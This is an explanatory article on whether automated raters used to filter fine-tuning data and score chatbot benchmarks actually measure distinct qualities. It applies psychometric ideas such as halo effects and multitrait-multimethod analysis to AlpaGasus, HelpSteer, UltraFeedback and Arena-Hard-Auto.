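# Do automated quality raters for fine-tuning data measure distinct things?

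## How automated raters filter fine-tuning data, and what it means for them to measure different things

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model already trained to predict text from a very large corpus. The developer collects examples, each a prompt with a response, and trains the model to produce similar responses. The usual form is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT) because the examples supervise the output directly. It turns a model that continues text into one that answers questions, writes code on request and declines some requests. The content of the examples therefore matters a good deal, but few developers can read them all.

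Many developers use automated raters to filter fine-tuning data. A rater, which may be a prompted language model (an "LLM judge"), a reward model or a small classifier, scores each candidate example on a criterion such as helpfulness, correctness or safety, and a filter keeps the examples that score well. A developer who uses several criteria presumably expects each one to add something the others lack. But if the scores for helpfulness, correctness and safety rise and fall together, they measure roughly the same thing, and a filter on all three selects for whatever they have in common.

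### From a pool of examples to a trained model

Filtering starts with a pool of human-written answers, saved conversations, or responses that another model has generated. In the survey *Unleashing the Power of Data Tsunami*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2024) divide the filtering process into a function that scores every example and a rule that uses the scores to select a subset. The rule is usually simple. It commonly keeps every example that scores above a fixed threshold, or a fixed share of the ranking, such as the top tenth. The scores may come from a language model that follows a rating prompt, or from a reward model, which has learned from preference or rating data to output a single number for a response. Qin, Yang and colleagues break quality down into the integrity, accuracy and rationality of an example, and observe that existing methods tend to combine these into one score that covers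 them only implicitly.

The model is then trained on the examples that pass the filter. For each example, it predicts the response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the loss is the sum of −log P(token | everything before it) over the tokens of the response. Lowering the loss makes that exact response more probable. The loss doesn't distinguish the traits that raised the response's score from its other traits, such as its tone, length or opinions. Filtering by a score therefore also shifts any unmeasured trait that correlates with it.

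A developer who uses several criteria also needs a way to combine them. LLM-jp-4, a recent pair of Japanese and English models, has about the strictest rule possible. According to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the developers used the open model gpt-oss-120b to write most of the responses and to rate every response from 1 to 5 on accuracy, fluency, detail, relevance and overall quality. They kept only responses that scored 5 on all five. Even so, most prompts kept a response. Of 100,000 science and technology prompts, about 90,000 still had one after filtering when the writing model had reasoned at high effort, and about 64,000 when it had reasoned at low effort. These counts also include losses to two other filters, for formatting and for questions about the model itself, so the share with perfect ratings was higher.

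Filtering on an average lets a strong score on one criterion make up for a weak score on another. *Bagpiper* (2026), which describes a model for audio tasks, kept fine-tuning examples whose average score over five criteria exceeded 3. Two raters scored the same pool. With Qwen3-235B-A22B, half of the averages lay between 3.00 and 3.38, and the filter kept 75% of the pool. With gpt-oss-120b, half lay between 4.75 and 4.94, and the filter kept everything. The same threshold had different effects because the raters used the scale differently, so a threshold is meaningful only for a particular rater.

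### AlpaGasus, an early case

*AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known early filter of this kind. It was applied to Alpaca, a set of 52,002 examples whose responses Stanford researchers had generated with OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Many of the responses were poor, and some were wrong or contained no answer. Chen, Li and colleagues prompted ChatGPT to score each example from 0 to 5 on one named dimension and then explain the score. They chose accuracy as the dimension and set the threshold at 4.5, which left 9,229 examples, or just under 18%.

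They then fine-tuned LLaMA models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on the filtered set and on the full one, using the same training script. GPT-4 compared the answers and preferred those of the filtered model on all four test sets. Three human participants compared the 13-billion-parameter versions on 160 prompts, and the filtered model won 63, tied 64 and lost 33. A model trained on 9,000 randomly chosen examples did clearly worse than the filtered one, so the gain came partly from which examples the scores selected, not just from using fewer. However, filtering lowered the smaller model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 40.9 to 38.8.

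The accuracy score appears to have partly measured detail. When Chen and colleagues lowered the threshold from 4.5 to 4.0, about 39,000 examples passed. ChatGPT graded in half-point steps, so about 30,000 of these, well over half of the pool, had scored exactly 4.0. Whether they passed the original filter therefore depended on what separated a 4.0 from a 4.5. In some of the rated examples in the paper's appendix, the difference seems to be detail. One example, from a human-written dataset called Dolly that went through the same filter, asked for at least seven crops that grow in California. The response listed seven, and ChatGPT called the list accurate but gave it 4.0 because it could have been more comprehensive. A correct one-line definition of a bicameral legislature also received 4.0, with a remark that more information or examples would have helped. Both scores fall below the original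 threshold. These are only a few cases, and ChatGPT produced each explanation after the score, so the explanations may not describe what determined the scores.

Chen and colleagues also replaced "accuracy" with "helpfulness" in the prompt and trained on about 2,000 examples instead of 9,000. The smaller set does not show that the rater measured a different property, because a rater that ranked the examples in the same order but graded more harshly would also leave fewer of them. Settling the question would require knowing how far the two sets overlap or how strongly the two scores correlate.

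Although its prompt did not mention code, the filter also removed 88% of the examples that mentioned a programming language, compared with 82% of the whole pool. The resulting model showed no advantage in coding, which the paper attributes to this imbalance in the data.

### Constructs, correlations and the general factor

Psychologists and educational testers have dealt with problems like this for a century. They call the underlying property that a score should measure a construct. Helpfulness, for example, can't be observed directly, so a developer writes a criterion, and a rater's score on that criterion serves as a proxy. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) applies this framework to LLM judges. It links reliability to random error, which makes the same procedure give different results when repeated, and validity to systematic error, which makes a score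 consistently reflect something other than its construct. Early work on LLM judges mostly tested whether their scores agreed with human scores on the same criterion, which gives little evidence about whether the score for one criterion also reflects another.

Correlation measures how closely two scores move together. It runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that one score rises in exact proportion to the other and 0 means no linear relation. When many scores correlate positively with each other, a single underlying variable, which statisticians call a general factor, may account for most of what they share. Work on the Arena-Hard-Auto benchmark uses the term "factor collapse" for the extreme case, in which a rater's separate criteria merge almost entirely. Discriminant validity is the degree to which scores for different constructs can be told apart in the data.

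If three raters' scores each have a variance of 1, the total variance is 3, and if every pair correlates at r, the sum of the scores has a variance of 3 + 6r. Dividing that sum by √3, so that its weights have unit length, gives the first principal component, the single weighted combination of the scores that carries the most variance. Its variance is 1 + 2r, so its share of the total is (1 + 2r)/3. At r = 0.9, the share is 93%.

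A filter can have three raters each pass the top half of the pool and keep only the examples that pass all three. If the scores are jointly normal with correlation r between each pair of raters, the share that passes any given two is 1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π), and the share that passes all three is 1/8 + 3·arcsin(r)/(4π).

| Correlation of each pair | Variance in the first component | Pass one rater | Pass two | Pass all three |
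|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 0.3 | 53% | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 93% | 50% | 43% | 39% |

Independent raters each halve the data that remains. At a correlation of 0.9, the second and third raters together remove only about a fifth of what the first let through, so a developer who pays for three passes over the data gets little more filtering than from one. The table also shows that the first component explains a third of the variance when the raters are uncorrelated, and more than half at a modest correlation of 0.3. A figure such as "the first component explains 53%" is therefore weak evidence that the raters measure one thing.

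The threshold also affects how much data gets through. If each rater passes only the top tenth, three independent raters would together pass 0.1% of the data, while three raters whose scores correlate at 0.9 would pass between 5% and 6%. Even in the correlated case, the later raters remove over 40% of what the first one passed. These extra cuts depend on the small part of each score that the other raters do not share, which may be real information about a separate construct or noise.

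Low correlations need as much suspicion as high ones. Suppose two scores measure the same construct, each with enough random error that a repeat of the rating correlates with the original at only 0.6. The two scores will then also correlate at about 0.6, and they may look like different measurements. Range restriction has a similar effect, because a score that hardly varies in a sample correlates more weakly with everything else. The LLM-jp-4 data are an extreme case. Every response that survives the filter has the same five scores, so no correlation between them can be computed. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) makes a related point about reliability figures, which also depend on how much the rated responses vary, so a low figure may reflect the sample rather than the rater. The paper recommends checking each item of a rater's checklist against labels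 known to be right, and counting false passes and false failures. In its setting, where responses are evaluated against checklists, a cut-off on the raters' scores let more responses through than the same cut-off on the correct labels.

### Why two scores might correlate

Suppose a rater's scores for helpfulness and correctness correlate at 0.8 across a pool. That correlation could arise in at least three ways.

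Scores for different qualities may correlate because the qualities occur together in the texts. A writer who knows a subject tends to get the facts right and explain them well, and a wrong answer is seldom helpful. If two qualities really do go together, a perfect rater's scores for them would be highly correlated, and a lack of correlation would indicate rater error. For essay scoring, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) attributes the raw correlations between criteria largely to real differences in ability, and does not treat them alone as evidence of rater error.

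The correlation may also come from the rater. When a rater's overall impression influences each separate judgment, the scores correlate more than the rated texts justify, which is called halo. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920 in ratings of people. In one of his examples, ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at .63, which seemed far too high to be true. A language model that scores five criteria in one reply could easily do something similar, since it predicts each score from text that includes the scores it has already written.

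The remaining possibility is that a surface cue affects both scores. Length is the cue usually suspected. If a rater scores longer answers higher on both helpfulness and correctness, the two scores will correlate even when neither has much to do with what it is meant to measure. Formatting and a confident tone could have the same effect.

Ratings can also overlap because the developer's instructions define them that way. To build data for a later stage of training, the LLM-jp-4 team had gpt-oss-120b rate safety from 1 to 5, and the prompt assigns a 3 to a response that is "Safe but not useful", so a safe response loses safety points if it isn't useful. The team's helpfulness prompt combines usefulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and specificity into one score. Instructions like these can produce some correlation between safety and helpfulness scores without any psychological cause.

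The correlation of 0.8 doesn't show which account is right, but the answer matters for a filter. If good texts tend to be good in several ways, the extra criteria are redundant but harmless, and the developer can save money by dropping some. A halo effect is worse, because a polished but wrong answer will get a high correctness score for its polish, when the score is meant to catch such answers. If the scores depend on a surface cue, the filter selects for that cue, and the model learns to produce it.

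### Crossing traits with methods

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) argue that every test score is a "trait-method unit" whose variation comes partly from the trait and partly from the way it is measured. These two parts can't be separated using only one method, so their classic approach is to measure several traits by each of several methods and put all the correlations into one matrix.

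They set four requirements for the matrix. First, measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate substantially. Second, that correlation should be higher than the correlations between measures that share neither trait nor method. Third, it should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. Fourth, the pattern of correlations among the traits should be similar whichever methods are used. The first requirement tests convergent validity, and the other three test discriminant validity. A test can therefore fail by correlating too highly with tests meant to measure something else.

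One of their examples comes from a 1934 study of schoolchildren, in which classmates rated each other on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and a word-association test measured the same four traits. Within the classmates' ratings, different traits correlated at .63 to .78, nearly as high as the reliability of the ratings (.74 to .89). Ratings and test scores for the same trait correlated at only .10 to .16. Together, these correlations suggest that the ratings mostly captured how much classmates liked a child, or something similar, though they can't establish exactly what. Someone who saw only the ratings might have concluded that courteous children are honest and hard-working.

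Campbell and Fiske also note that raters can be treated as methods, which is the version of their approach that suits automated filters. Suppose two language models, A and B, each score texts for helpfulness and correctness. If good texts are good in several ways, A's helpfulness score should correlate with B's correctness score almost as well as with A's own correctness score. If the scores instead reflect a halo from each model's own overall impression, the correlation within A will be high and the one between A and B will be much lower. The difference between the two correlations estimates what the rater contributes.

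This comparison is weakest when both models respond to the same surface cue. If both reward length, for example, A's helpfulness score will correlate with B's correctness score because of length, and the matrix will look just as it would if helpfulness and correctness were related. Campbell and Fiske met this problem in data from a study of animal drives, where high correlations across both traits and methods could have come from related traits or from related methods. Their remedy was to choose methods as different from each other as possible, but two language models trained on much the same text are not very different. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) relies on human ratings as its main check for a similar reason, since LLM judges and the models they rate both work in text and may share biases. For correctness, an answer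 key or a program that runs the code would be a better second method than another LLM. Helpfulness has no such key, and human raters, the obvious alternative, also show halo.

### Edits, separate prompts and length

An experimenter can learn more by changing the texts. Adding a factual error without changing the length or style should lower the correctness score but not the fluency score. If fluency falls too, that suggests a halo effect. If padding that adds no information raises every score, the rater is responding to length. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, designed 18 kinds of edit like these for summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of tables. Each targets one aspect of quality, such as grammar or contradiction of the source, and human annotators checked which criteria it should affect.

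Edits can also reveal that a rater does not measure the intended construct at all. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven LLM raters on whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. They measured the probability that a verdict stays the same after an edit that should not matter (S) and the probability that it changes after an edit that should (R). Changing "may improve performance" to "improves performance" should matter, for example, because the two claims call for different evidence. Human annotators decided which edits changed the correct verdict. With the raters set to comparable levels of stability, S was 0.945 and R was 0.319, so the raters missed about two thirds of the relevant changes. A rater that gave every text the same verdict would score 1 on S and 0 on R, so a high S alone does not show that a rater is good. The study tested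 judgments of single claims, not the filtering of training data, but a filter that depends on a correctness score needs the same kind of sensitivity.

A cheaper precaution against halo is to score each criterion in a separate call, so that one score cannot influence the next. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) makes separate calls its main procedure for this reason and uses whole-rubric calls for comparison. If the correlations between criteria are lower with separate calls than with whole-rubric calls on the same pool, the joint prompt was inflating them. If the correlations are about the same, halo is still possible, because the same overall impression of an example may affect the score in every call.

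Length is easier to test than most cues because it can be counted. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) took the 1,000 longest responses in Alpaca and looked up their AlpaGasus-style grades. Most had scored 3.5, well below the threshold, and few were among the top-graded examples. ChatGPT's accuracy grades were therefore not simply a measure of length, even if some of its explanations mentioned a need for more detail.

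Yet the long examples made better training data than the 1,000 examples with the highest grades. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on each set, both GPT-4 and PaLM-2 preferred the model trained on long responses. Its answers were also longer, and LLM judges may favour length. To address this, the researchers forced changes in the length of the answers, and they report that the advantage held. People told to disregard length also preferred this model to one trained on all of Alpaca in 71% of 425 judgments. The result is evidence against the idea that length explains the grades, and against the idea that the grades identify the most useful examples.

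A developer can also limit the influence of length directly. Preference training uses pairs of better and worse responses to teach a model to favour one response over another. When the LLM-jp-4 team chose these pairs, it discarded any in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. This reduces the effect of length on the selected pairs but doesn't show how much length had affected the scores.

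### Examples, datasets and models

A correlation always belongs to some unit, and with language models there are several to choose from. Scores can correlate across single examples, across the averages of whole datasets, or across models. These correlations can differ in size and even in sign. Imagine three datasets of three examples each, with scores out of 10 for helpfulness and safety:

| Dataset | Helpfulness | Safety | Average of each |
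|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2, 3, 4 | 4, 3, 2 | 3 and 3 |
| Y | 4, 5, 6 | 6, 5, 4 | 5 and 5 |
| Z | 6, 7, 8 | 8, 7, 6 | 7 and 7 |

Within each dataset, helpfulness and safety have a correlation of −1, so the more helpful examples are less safe. The datasets' average scores have a correlation of +1, perhaps because one team worked more carefully than another. When all nine examples are pooled, the correlation is 0.6. All three figures are correct, but a developer who filters dataset Y for helpfulness will make it less safe, even though the datasets with higher average helpfulness also have higher average safety.

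Studies of LLMs often treat each model as one data point. The psychometric study of 25 models, for instance, builds a multitrait-multimethod matrix that correlates the models' answers on a new questionnaire with their scores on an established personality inventory. Such a matrix describes how models differ from each other. A developer cannot use it to determine whether two scores would separate the examples in a training pool, where the texts may all come from one model and differ in other ways.

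Quality means something different for a single example than for a whole dataset. In *What is data quality?*, Xie imagines that the best document on the web exists in a million copies. A filter that takes the million highest-scoring documents would return only copies of that document. Removing duplicates fixes this case, but a score for one example still cannot take account of what else is in the set. Xie concludes that quality is a property of the process that generates the data, and that the way to measure it is to train a model and test it on the tasks that matter.

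Even that measure can depend on the training settings. Moon, Seo and Lim (2025), in *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data*, compared the 1,000 longest Alpaca responses with LIMA, a set of 1,000 hand-curated examples. They trained Llama-2-7B on each dataset under 16 combinations of learning rate, schedule, batch size and number of passes over the data, and had GPT-4o judge the results. Which dataset looked better depended on the combination. At the best settings they found, the long responses arguably still came out ahead, as Zhao and colleagues had reported, but a researcher who tried only one combination could have concluded that either dataset was better.

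## Helpfulness and correctness in the HelpSteer datasets

Reward models that score several qualities separately learn from labelled examples, and many of the labels come from a few public datasets. In *HelpSteer* (2023), Wang, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA describe one such dataset, which people scored by hand. They gathered 10,459 prompts, many of them office tasks such as summarising a supplied text, and had one in-house model write four responses to each. About 200 annotators scored the responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, with one annotator per response. Correctness covers both the absence of errors and the presence of every relevant fact. Coherence means consistency and clarity, complexity means the expertise needed to write the response, and verbosity means the amount of detail. After quality checks, the dataset held 37,120 responses.

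The NVIDIA team tried to get cleaner labels in a second dataset, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong et al., 2024). They took most of the prompts from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, and paired each prompt with two responses from stronger and more varied models than before. At least three annotators scored each response. The team kept the three sets of scores that agreed best, and dropped responses whose helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points. They discarded about half of the annotations and ended with 21,362 responses.

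Wang and colleagues then trained a reward model to predict the annotators' scores by adding a layer with five outputs, one per attribute, to a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. They used this reward model to label about 100,000 fine-tuning conversations, and trained another model to write responses that match a requested set of scores. Any confusion between attributes in the original labels can therefore spread to far more text than the annotators read.

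### How each attribute relates to helpfulness

In each cell below, the first number is for HelpSteer and the second is for HelpSteer2. The last column, calculated from the published correlations and standard deviations, gives the average difference in helpfulness between responses one point apart on the attribute.

| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness | Standard deviation | Helpfulness per point |
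|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85, 0.94 | 0.99, 1.27 | 0.84, 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63, 0.50 | 0.77, 0.65 | 0.81, 0.97 |
| Complexity | 0.24, 0.18 | 0.82, 0.70 | 0.28, 0.33 |
| Verbosity | 0.26, 0.06 | 0.93, 0.76 | 0.27, 0.10 |

The correlation between coherence and helpfulness fell from 0.63 in the first dataset to 0.50 in the second because incoherent responses became rare. The average coherence score rose from 3.30 to 3.64 out of 4, and the scores bunched together near the top. Wang and colleagues give much the same explanation for the drop, which is an example of range restriction. It doesn't mean that annotators cared less about coherence, since a one-point difference in coherence went with a larger difference in helpfulness in the second dataset than in the first.

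The standard correction estimates what a correlation r would be if the standard deviation of the scores were u times as large. It is ru/√(1 + r²(u² − 1)), and it assumes that the slope of the regression line and the scatter around that line stay the same. With r = 0.498 and u = 0.770/0.649, the corrected correlation is 0.56, so the narrower range of coherence scores explains about half of the drop. Most of the rest probably comes from helpfulness, which varied more in HelpSteer2 for reasons unrelated to coherence. A coherence filter would remove few responses from a pool like this one, but those few would be much less helpful than average.

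Complexity follows the same pattern, but verbosity's slope fell along with its correlation. Range restriction alone would not cause that, so annotators in the second project do seem to have given less credit for detail.

In the first paper's regression, Wang and colleagues found that the other four attributes together explain 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness, and took this as a good account of what makes a response helpful. Correctness alone explains 72.7%, the square of its 0.8525 correlation with helpfulness, so the other three attributes add about 0.3 percentage points. Each contribution is statistically significant, but with 37,000 responses almost any contribution would be. Coherence correlates with helpfulness at 0.63 but adds almost no information about it beyond what correctness provides, so coherence and correctness must correlate at roughly 0.7 to 0.8.

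### What a correlation of 0.94 means

Helpfulness and correctness scores have a correlation of 0.94, so a response's two scores are usually close. The difference between them has a standard deviation of about 0.43 points, less than half of the one-point step annotators used.

Part of this closeness comes from the annotators. On the final HelpSteer2 data, two people who scored the same response agreed at 0.79 on both helpfulness and correctness, by a version of Cohen's kappa that behaves much like a correlation. This agreement is lower than the 0.94 correlation between the two attributes, but Campbell and Fiske required it to be higher.

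The 0.94 correlation may not be directly comparable with the 0.79 agreement between annotators, because it may come from the combined scores of three annotators, which contain less random error. But the average of three raters who agree at 0.79 has a reliability of only about 0.92. If the errors in the two attributes were independent, the expected correlation would be no higher than 0.92, even if helpfulness and correctness were the same thing. The observed correlation is higher, so the errors were probably shared, meaning that annotators who overrated a response for helpfulness tended to overrate it for correctness too. This could be a halo effect, or it could happen because an annotator who misses a factual error will find the answer both correct and helpful.

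Helpfulness and correctness are surely linked in part because wrong answers are seldom helpful. Their definitions also overlap because correctness includes completeness, so a response that omits something the user needed loses points on both.

The rise in correlation from 0.85 to 0.94 also has several possible causes. Wang and colleagues suggest that once nearly all responses are coherent, how helpful they are depends on their factual accuracy. Correctness scores were also more spread out in HelpSteer2, and the correction used above suggests that this alone would have raised the correlation from 0.85 to about 0.90. Better agreement among annotators may account for much of the remaining increase. The team also removed responses whose helpfulness annotators disagreed about, and some of those may have differed in helpfulness and correctness, such as an accurate answer to a slightly different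 question.

The figure means that a reward model trained on these labels has few examples from which to learn the difference between helpfulness and correctness, but it doesn't prove that the two are one construct. A cleaner test would have one group of people score helpfulness and another score correctness.

The overlap between helpfulness and correctness can be useful in training. When Wang and colleagues built 7,221 pairs for preference training, they chose the better response in each pair by helpfulness alone. The trained model's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model favours true answers over common falsehoods, rose from 0.603 to 0.632. They attribute the gain to the 0.94 correlation between the two ratings, which meant that the more helpful response was usually also the more correct one. Reinforcement learning from the reward model lowered the score to 0.563, even though correctness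 had the largest weight in the reward (0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence). The team suspects the score fell because the training data had few multiple-choice questions, while TruthfulQA was given as a multiple-choice test.

### UltraFeedback, with GPT-4 as the annotator

For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 prompts and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, respond to each. GPT-4 then scored all 255,864 responses from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Truthfulness means agreement with the facts and with the prompt, while honesty means that the model recognizes the limits of its knowledge and expresses uncertainty. The team compared GPT-4 with three human judges on 400 pairs of responses. GPT-4 agreed with each judge about 60% of the time, slightly more often than the judges agreed with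 each other. The comparison tested overall preference, so it could not show whether the four aspects were distinct.

Cui and colleagues report each model's average score on each aspect, which compares models rather than responses. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, report correlations across responses, but for a reward model's scores rather than GPT-4's own labels. They fine-tuned one model on each dataset, generated answers to 400 prompts, and scored them with ArmoRM, a reward model whose training data include both HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. They also counted how often two attributes in the original labels favour different responses to the same prompt, excluding ties.

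| Compared with helpfulness | Correlation, human labels | Correlation, ArmoRM scores | Labelled pairs in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer correctness | 0.85 | 0.98 | 3% |
| HelpSteer coherence | 0.63 | 0.91 | 7% |
| HelpSteer complexity | 0.24 | 0.10 | 20% |
| HelpSteer verbosity | 0.26 | −0.16 | 23% |
| UltraFeedback instruction following | – | 0.88 | 16% |
| UltraFeedback honesty | – | 0.85 | 18% |
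| UltraFeedback truthfulness | – | 0.81 | 19% |

Correctness and coherence correlate much more strongly with helpfulness in ArmoRM's scores than in the human scores. The comparison is rough because the two sets of scores cover different texts, and a trained model also smooths away the random error that lowers correlations between human scores. But a developer who filters data with such a reward model relies on its scores, and in these answers those scores barely distinguish correctness from helpfulness.

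In UltraFeedback, however, GPT-4's aspect scores disagreed with its helpfulness score in 16% to 19% of pairs, nearly as often as helpfulness and complexity disagreed in HelpSteer. GPT-4 therefore did not simply give each response the same score four times. Some of the disagreement may be noise, which a conflict rate can't distinguish from a real difference between aspects.

Tsoi and Dönmez then trained models towards two attributes at once, using a form of preference training with an adjustable weight. With HelpSteer labels and only a tenth of the weight on helpfulness, ArmoRM's correctness score rose from 0.636 to 0.706 and its helpfulness score from 0.621 to 0.702. ArmoRM's scores for the two attributes correlate at 0.98, so they were almost bound to rise together. With UltraFeedback labels, every model got worse on the second aspect despite the high correlations. These models had begun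 writing very long and repetitive answers, and when the researchers blocked repetition, both scores recovered by 0.10 to 0.15. A correlation measured before training may not hold after training changes the kind of text the model writes.

Honesty and truthfulness seem especially hard to separate. *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (2024) describes a reward model that infers from a few choices which UltraFeedback aspect a user cares about. The model distinguished honesty from truthfulness less clearly than it distinguished either from helpfulness, which the paper attributes to the two terms' similar meanings. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which reuses the original prompts to produce new preference data, prints one sample instruction for each principle. The "truthfulness" instruction is to express uncertainty and the "honesty" instruction is to stick to the facts, the reverse of Cui and colleagues'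 definitions.

### Averages and separate scores

Cui and colleagues averaged the aspects to train their own reward model, and many later projects do the same. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (2024) trained a reward model with ten outputs, five from each dataset, and treated the mean of the four UltraFeedback aspects as "helpfulness". *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) uses the same mean to select training data. High correlations between the aspects do little harm here, since averaging several scores for roughly the same thing reduces random error. But averaging would also hide any real conflict between the aspects.

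Other methods depend on the differences between aspect scores. *MAPES* (2026) takes 36,000 UltraFeedback pairs and, for each aspect, subtracts the rejected response's score from the chosen one's. It then uses each pair to train a specialist model for the aspect with the largest positive gap. If the chosen response leads by two points on honesty and by one on everything else, the pair becomes an honesty example because of a one-point difference. If the aspects are closely related, that difference may well be noise.

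The scheme is still in wide use. According to *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of stock phrasing in research papers, the preference data for the open Tülu 3 models include 270,000 pairs that GPT-4o rated on the same four aspects. Newer reward models also keep separate outputs. ArmoRM has 19, and *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) averages five. Averaging makes each output's contribution to the total clear, but the five outputs could still mostly measure the same thing.

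Researchers also use the labels to evaluate other raters. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) tested 13 open models as judges against the scores in HelpSteer2, its successor HelpSteer3, and UltraFeedback. In such a test, a judge scores higher if it reproduces the annotators' confusion between attributes.

### What the five attributes leave out

A set of criteria can also miss something that matters to users. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used a language model to classify the justifications that annotators gave for preferring one response to another. Of these, 90.1% mentioned qualities close to the HelpSteer attributes, 5.9% mentioned style, and 1.4% mentioned flattery or agreement with the user. The guidelines told annotators to concentrate on substance, so these figures reflect the instructions more than what people generally want.

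Such instructions leave out how well an answer fits a particular user. Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaFeedback*, built 8,298 test cases, each with a description of a user, a question and two answers. Human evaluators judged which answer suited that user better and was more helpful. A reward model then estimated the five HelpSteer2 attributes for every answer. Across all the answers, Tao and colleagues found little correlation between any attribute and whether people had chosen the answer, and concluded that the five attributes don't capture personalisation.

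Their other results weaken that conclusion. Within a pair, the answer that people chose had the higher score about 70% of the time on each attribute, against 50% by chance. On the easiest questions about a specific user, verbosity alone identified the chosen answer 84% of the time, so the personalised answers were usually longer. The two findings are compatible if scores depend mostly on the question. For example, if the scores of the two answers to a question correlate at 0.9, an attribute that is higher for the chosen answer 70% of the time will correlate with people's choices at only about 0.12 across the whole set.

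Which finding matters depends on how a developer filters the data. Generating several answers to each question and keeping the highest-scoring one would tend to favour the personalised answers. A fixed score threshold compares answers to different questions, so it would keep personalised and generic answers at much more similar rates.

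## Five judging criteria in the Arena-Hard-Auto benchmark

Chatbot benchmarks also use LLM raters, and much of the evidence that separate criteria can merge comes from one such benchmark, Arena-Hard-Auto. It has 500 difficult queries from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two anonymous answers is better. An LLM rater compares each model's answer with that of a fixed baseline model, originally an early version of GPT-4, and gives one of five verdicts, from much better to much worse. The rater judges every pair in both orders, and a statistical model turns the resulting 1,000 verdicts per model into a single score. LMSYS (2024), the group that built the benchmark, reports 89.1% agreement between its ranking of 20 leading models and the human ranking. That figure applies only to the overall verdict, because the standard prompt doesn't include instructions to score separate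 criteria.

### Style and the overall verdict

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) added five criteria to the raters' prompt. Correctness covers factual accuracy and following the user's instructions. Completeness means the answer contains everything its reader needs, and safety means answering only the safe parts of a harmful request. Conciseness means not rambling, and style means varied, friendly prose without formulaic introductions or long lists. The prompt included instructions not to mix the criteria and to choose a tie when in doubt. The models compared were mostly fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, along with a few GPT models and opt-125m, a tiny model from 2022.

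The researchers correlated the models' scores on each criterion with their overall scores and averaged the results over four raters. The average correlation was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. Most models had nearly the same safety score, so safety could barely affect the ranking.

Feuer and colleagues conclude that raters favour style over substance. The correlations alone can't establish this, because a rater's overall impression could equally well determine its style score. A sample answer in the paper's appendix suggests that it did. The answer comes from the top-scoring model, a fine-tuned Llama. It opens with "What a fantastic idea!", contains one list after another and ends by wishing the user luck. Generic introductions, long lists and pat summaries all count as faults under the style criterion. If the sample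 is typical, the model received the best style scores for answers that should have been marked down on style, which is what a halo effect would produce.

The team also edited this model's answers and measured how much its overall score fell. Making the tone sarcastic lowered the score by 96%, and compressing the answers lowered it by 63%, perhaps partly because compression removed useful content. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered it by only 13%. These edits differ in size, since a sarcastic rewrite alters every sentence and the factual edit alters one. The separate correctness score, which this comparison leaves out, may have reflected the errors better. But a developer who filters on a single overall score would presumably want a false claim to lower it by more than 13%.

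Optimising for such verdicts has side effects. Feuer and colleagues gave three fine-tuned Llama models a round of preference training on UltraFeedback. The models' Arena-Hard-Auto scores rose by 5 to 23 points, while their scores on tests of world knowledge fell by 1.0 to 1.8 points. Their safety scores rose by 0.4 to 5.0 points.

### Four measures for a set of criteria

A year later, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, examined the same five criteria more formally. Their raters were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-Turbo and two open reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B, which they ran both with and without explicit reasoning. In a single reply, a rater scores all five criteria, assesses how much weight each deserves for the task, and gives its verdict. The analysis converts the five scores and the verdict to a 1-to-5 scale.

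Schematic adherence is the share of the variance in the verdict that the criterion scores explain. It comes from a regression over single judgments:

verdict = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + b₃ × safety + b₄ × conciseness + b₅ × style + error

The explained share is R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the verdict from its mean). Feuer and colleagues also fit a version that includes the squares and products of the scores, and report the larger R². A value near 1 means some fixed combination of the scores closely reproduces the verdict.

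Cronbach's alpha measures whether the scores for one criterion are consistent across questions. With n questions, it is

α = n/(n − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the questions' scores / variance of their total)

where the variances are taken across the compared models. If the models that get high correctness scores on one question also tend to get them on others, alpha is high. It also rises with the number of questions. For scores with equal variances, 500 questions yield an alpha of 0.9 when the average correlation between two questions is only about 0.018. High values are therefore easy to reach in this benchmark.

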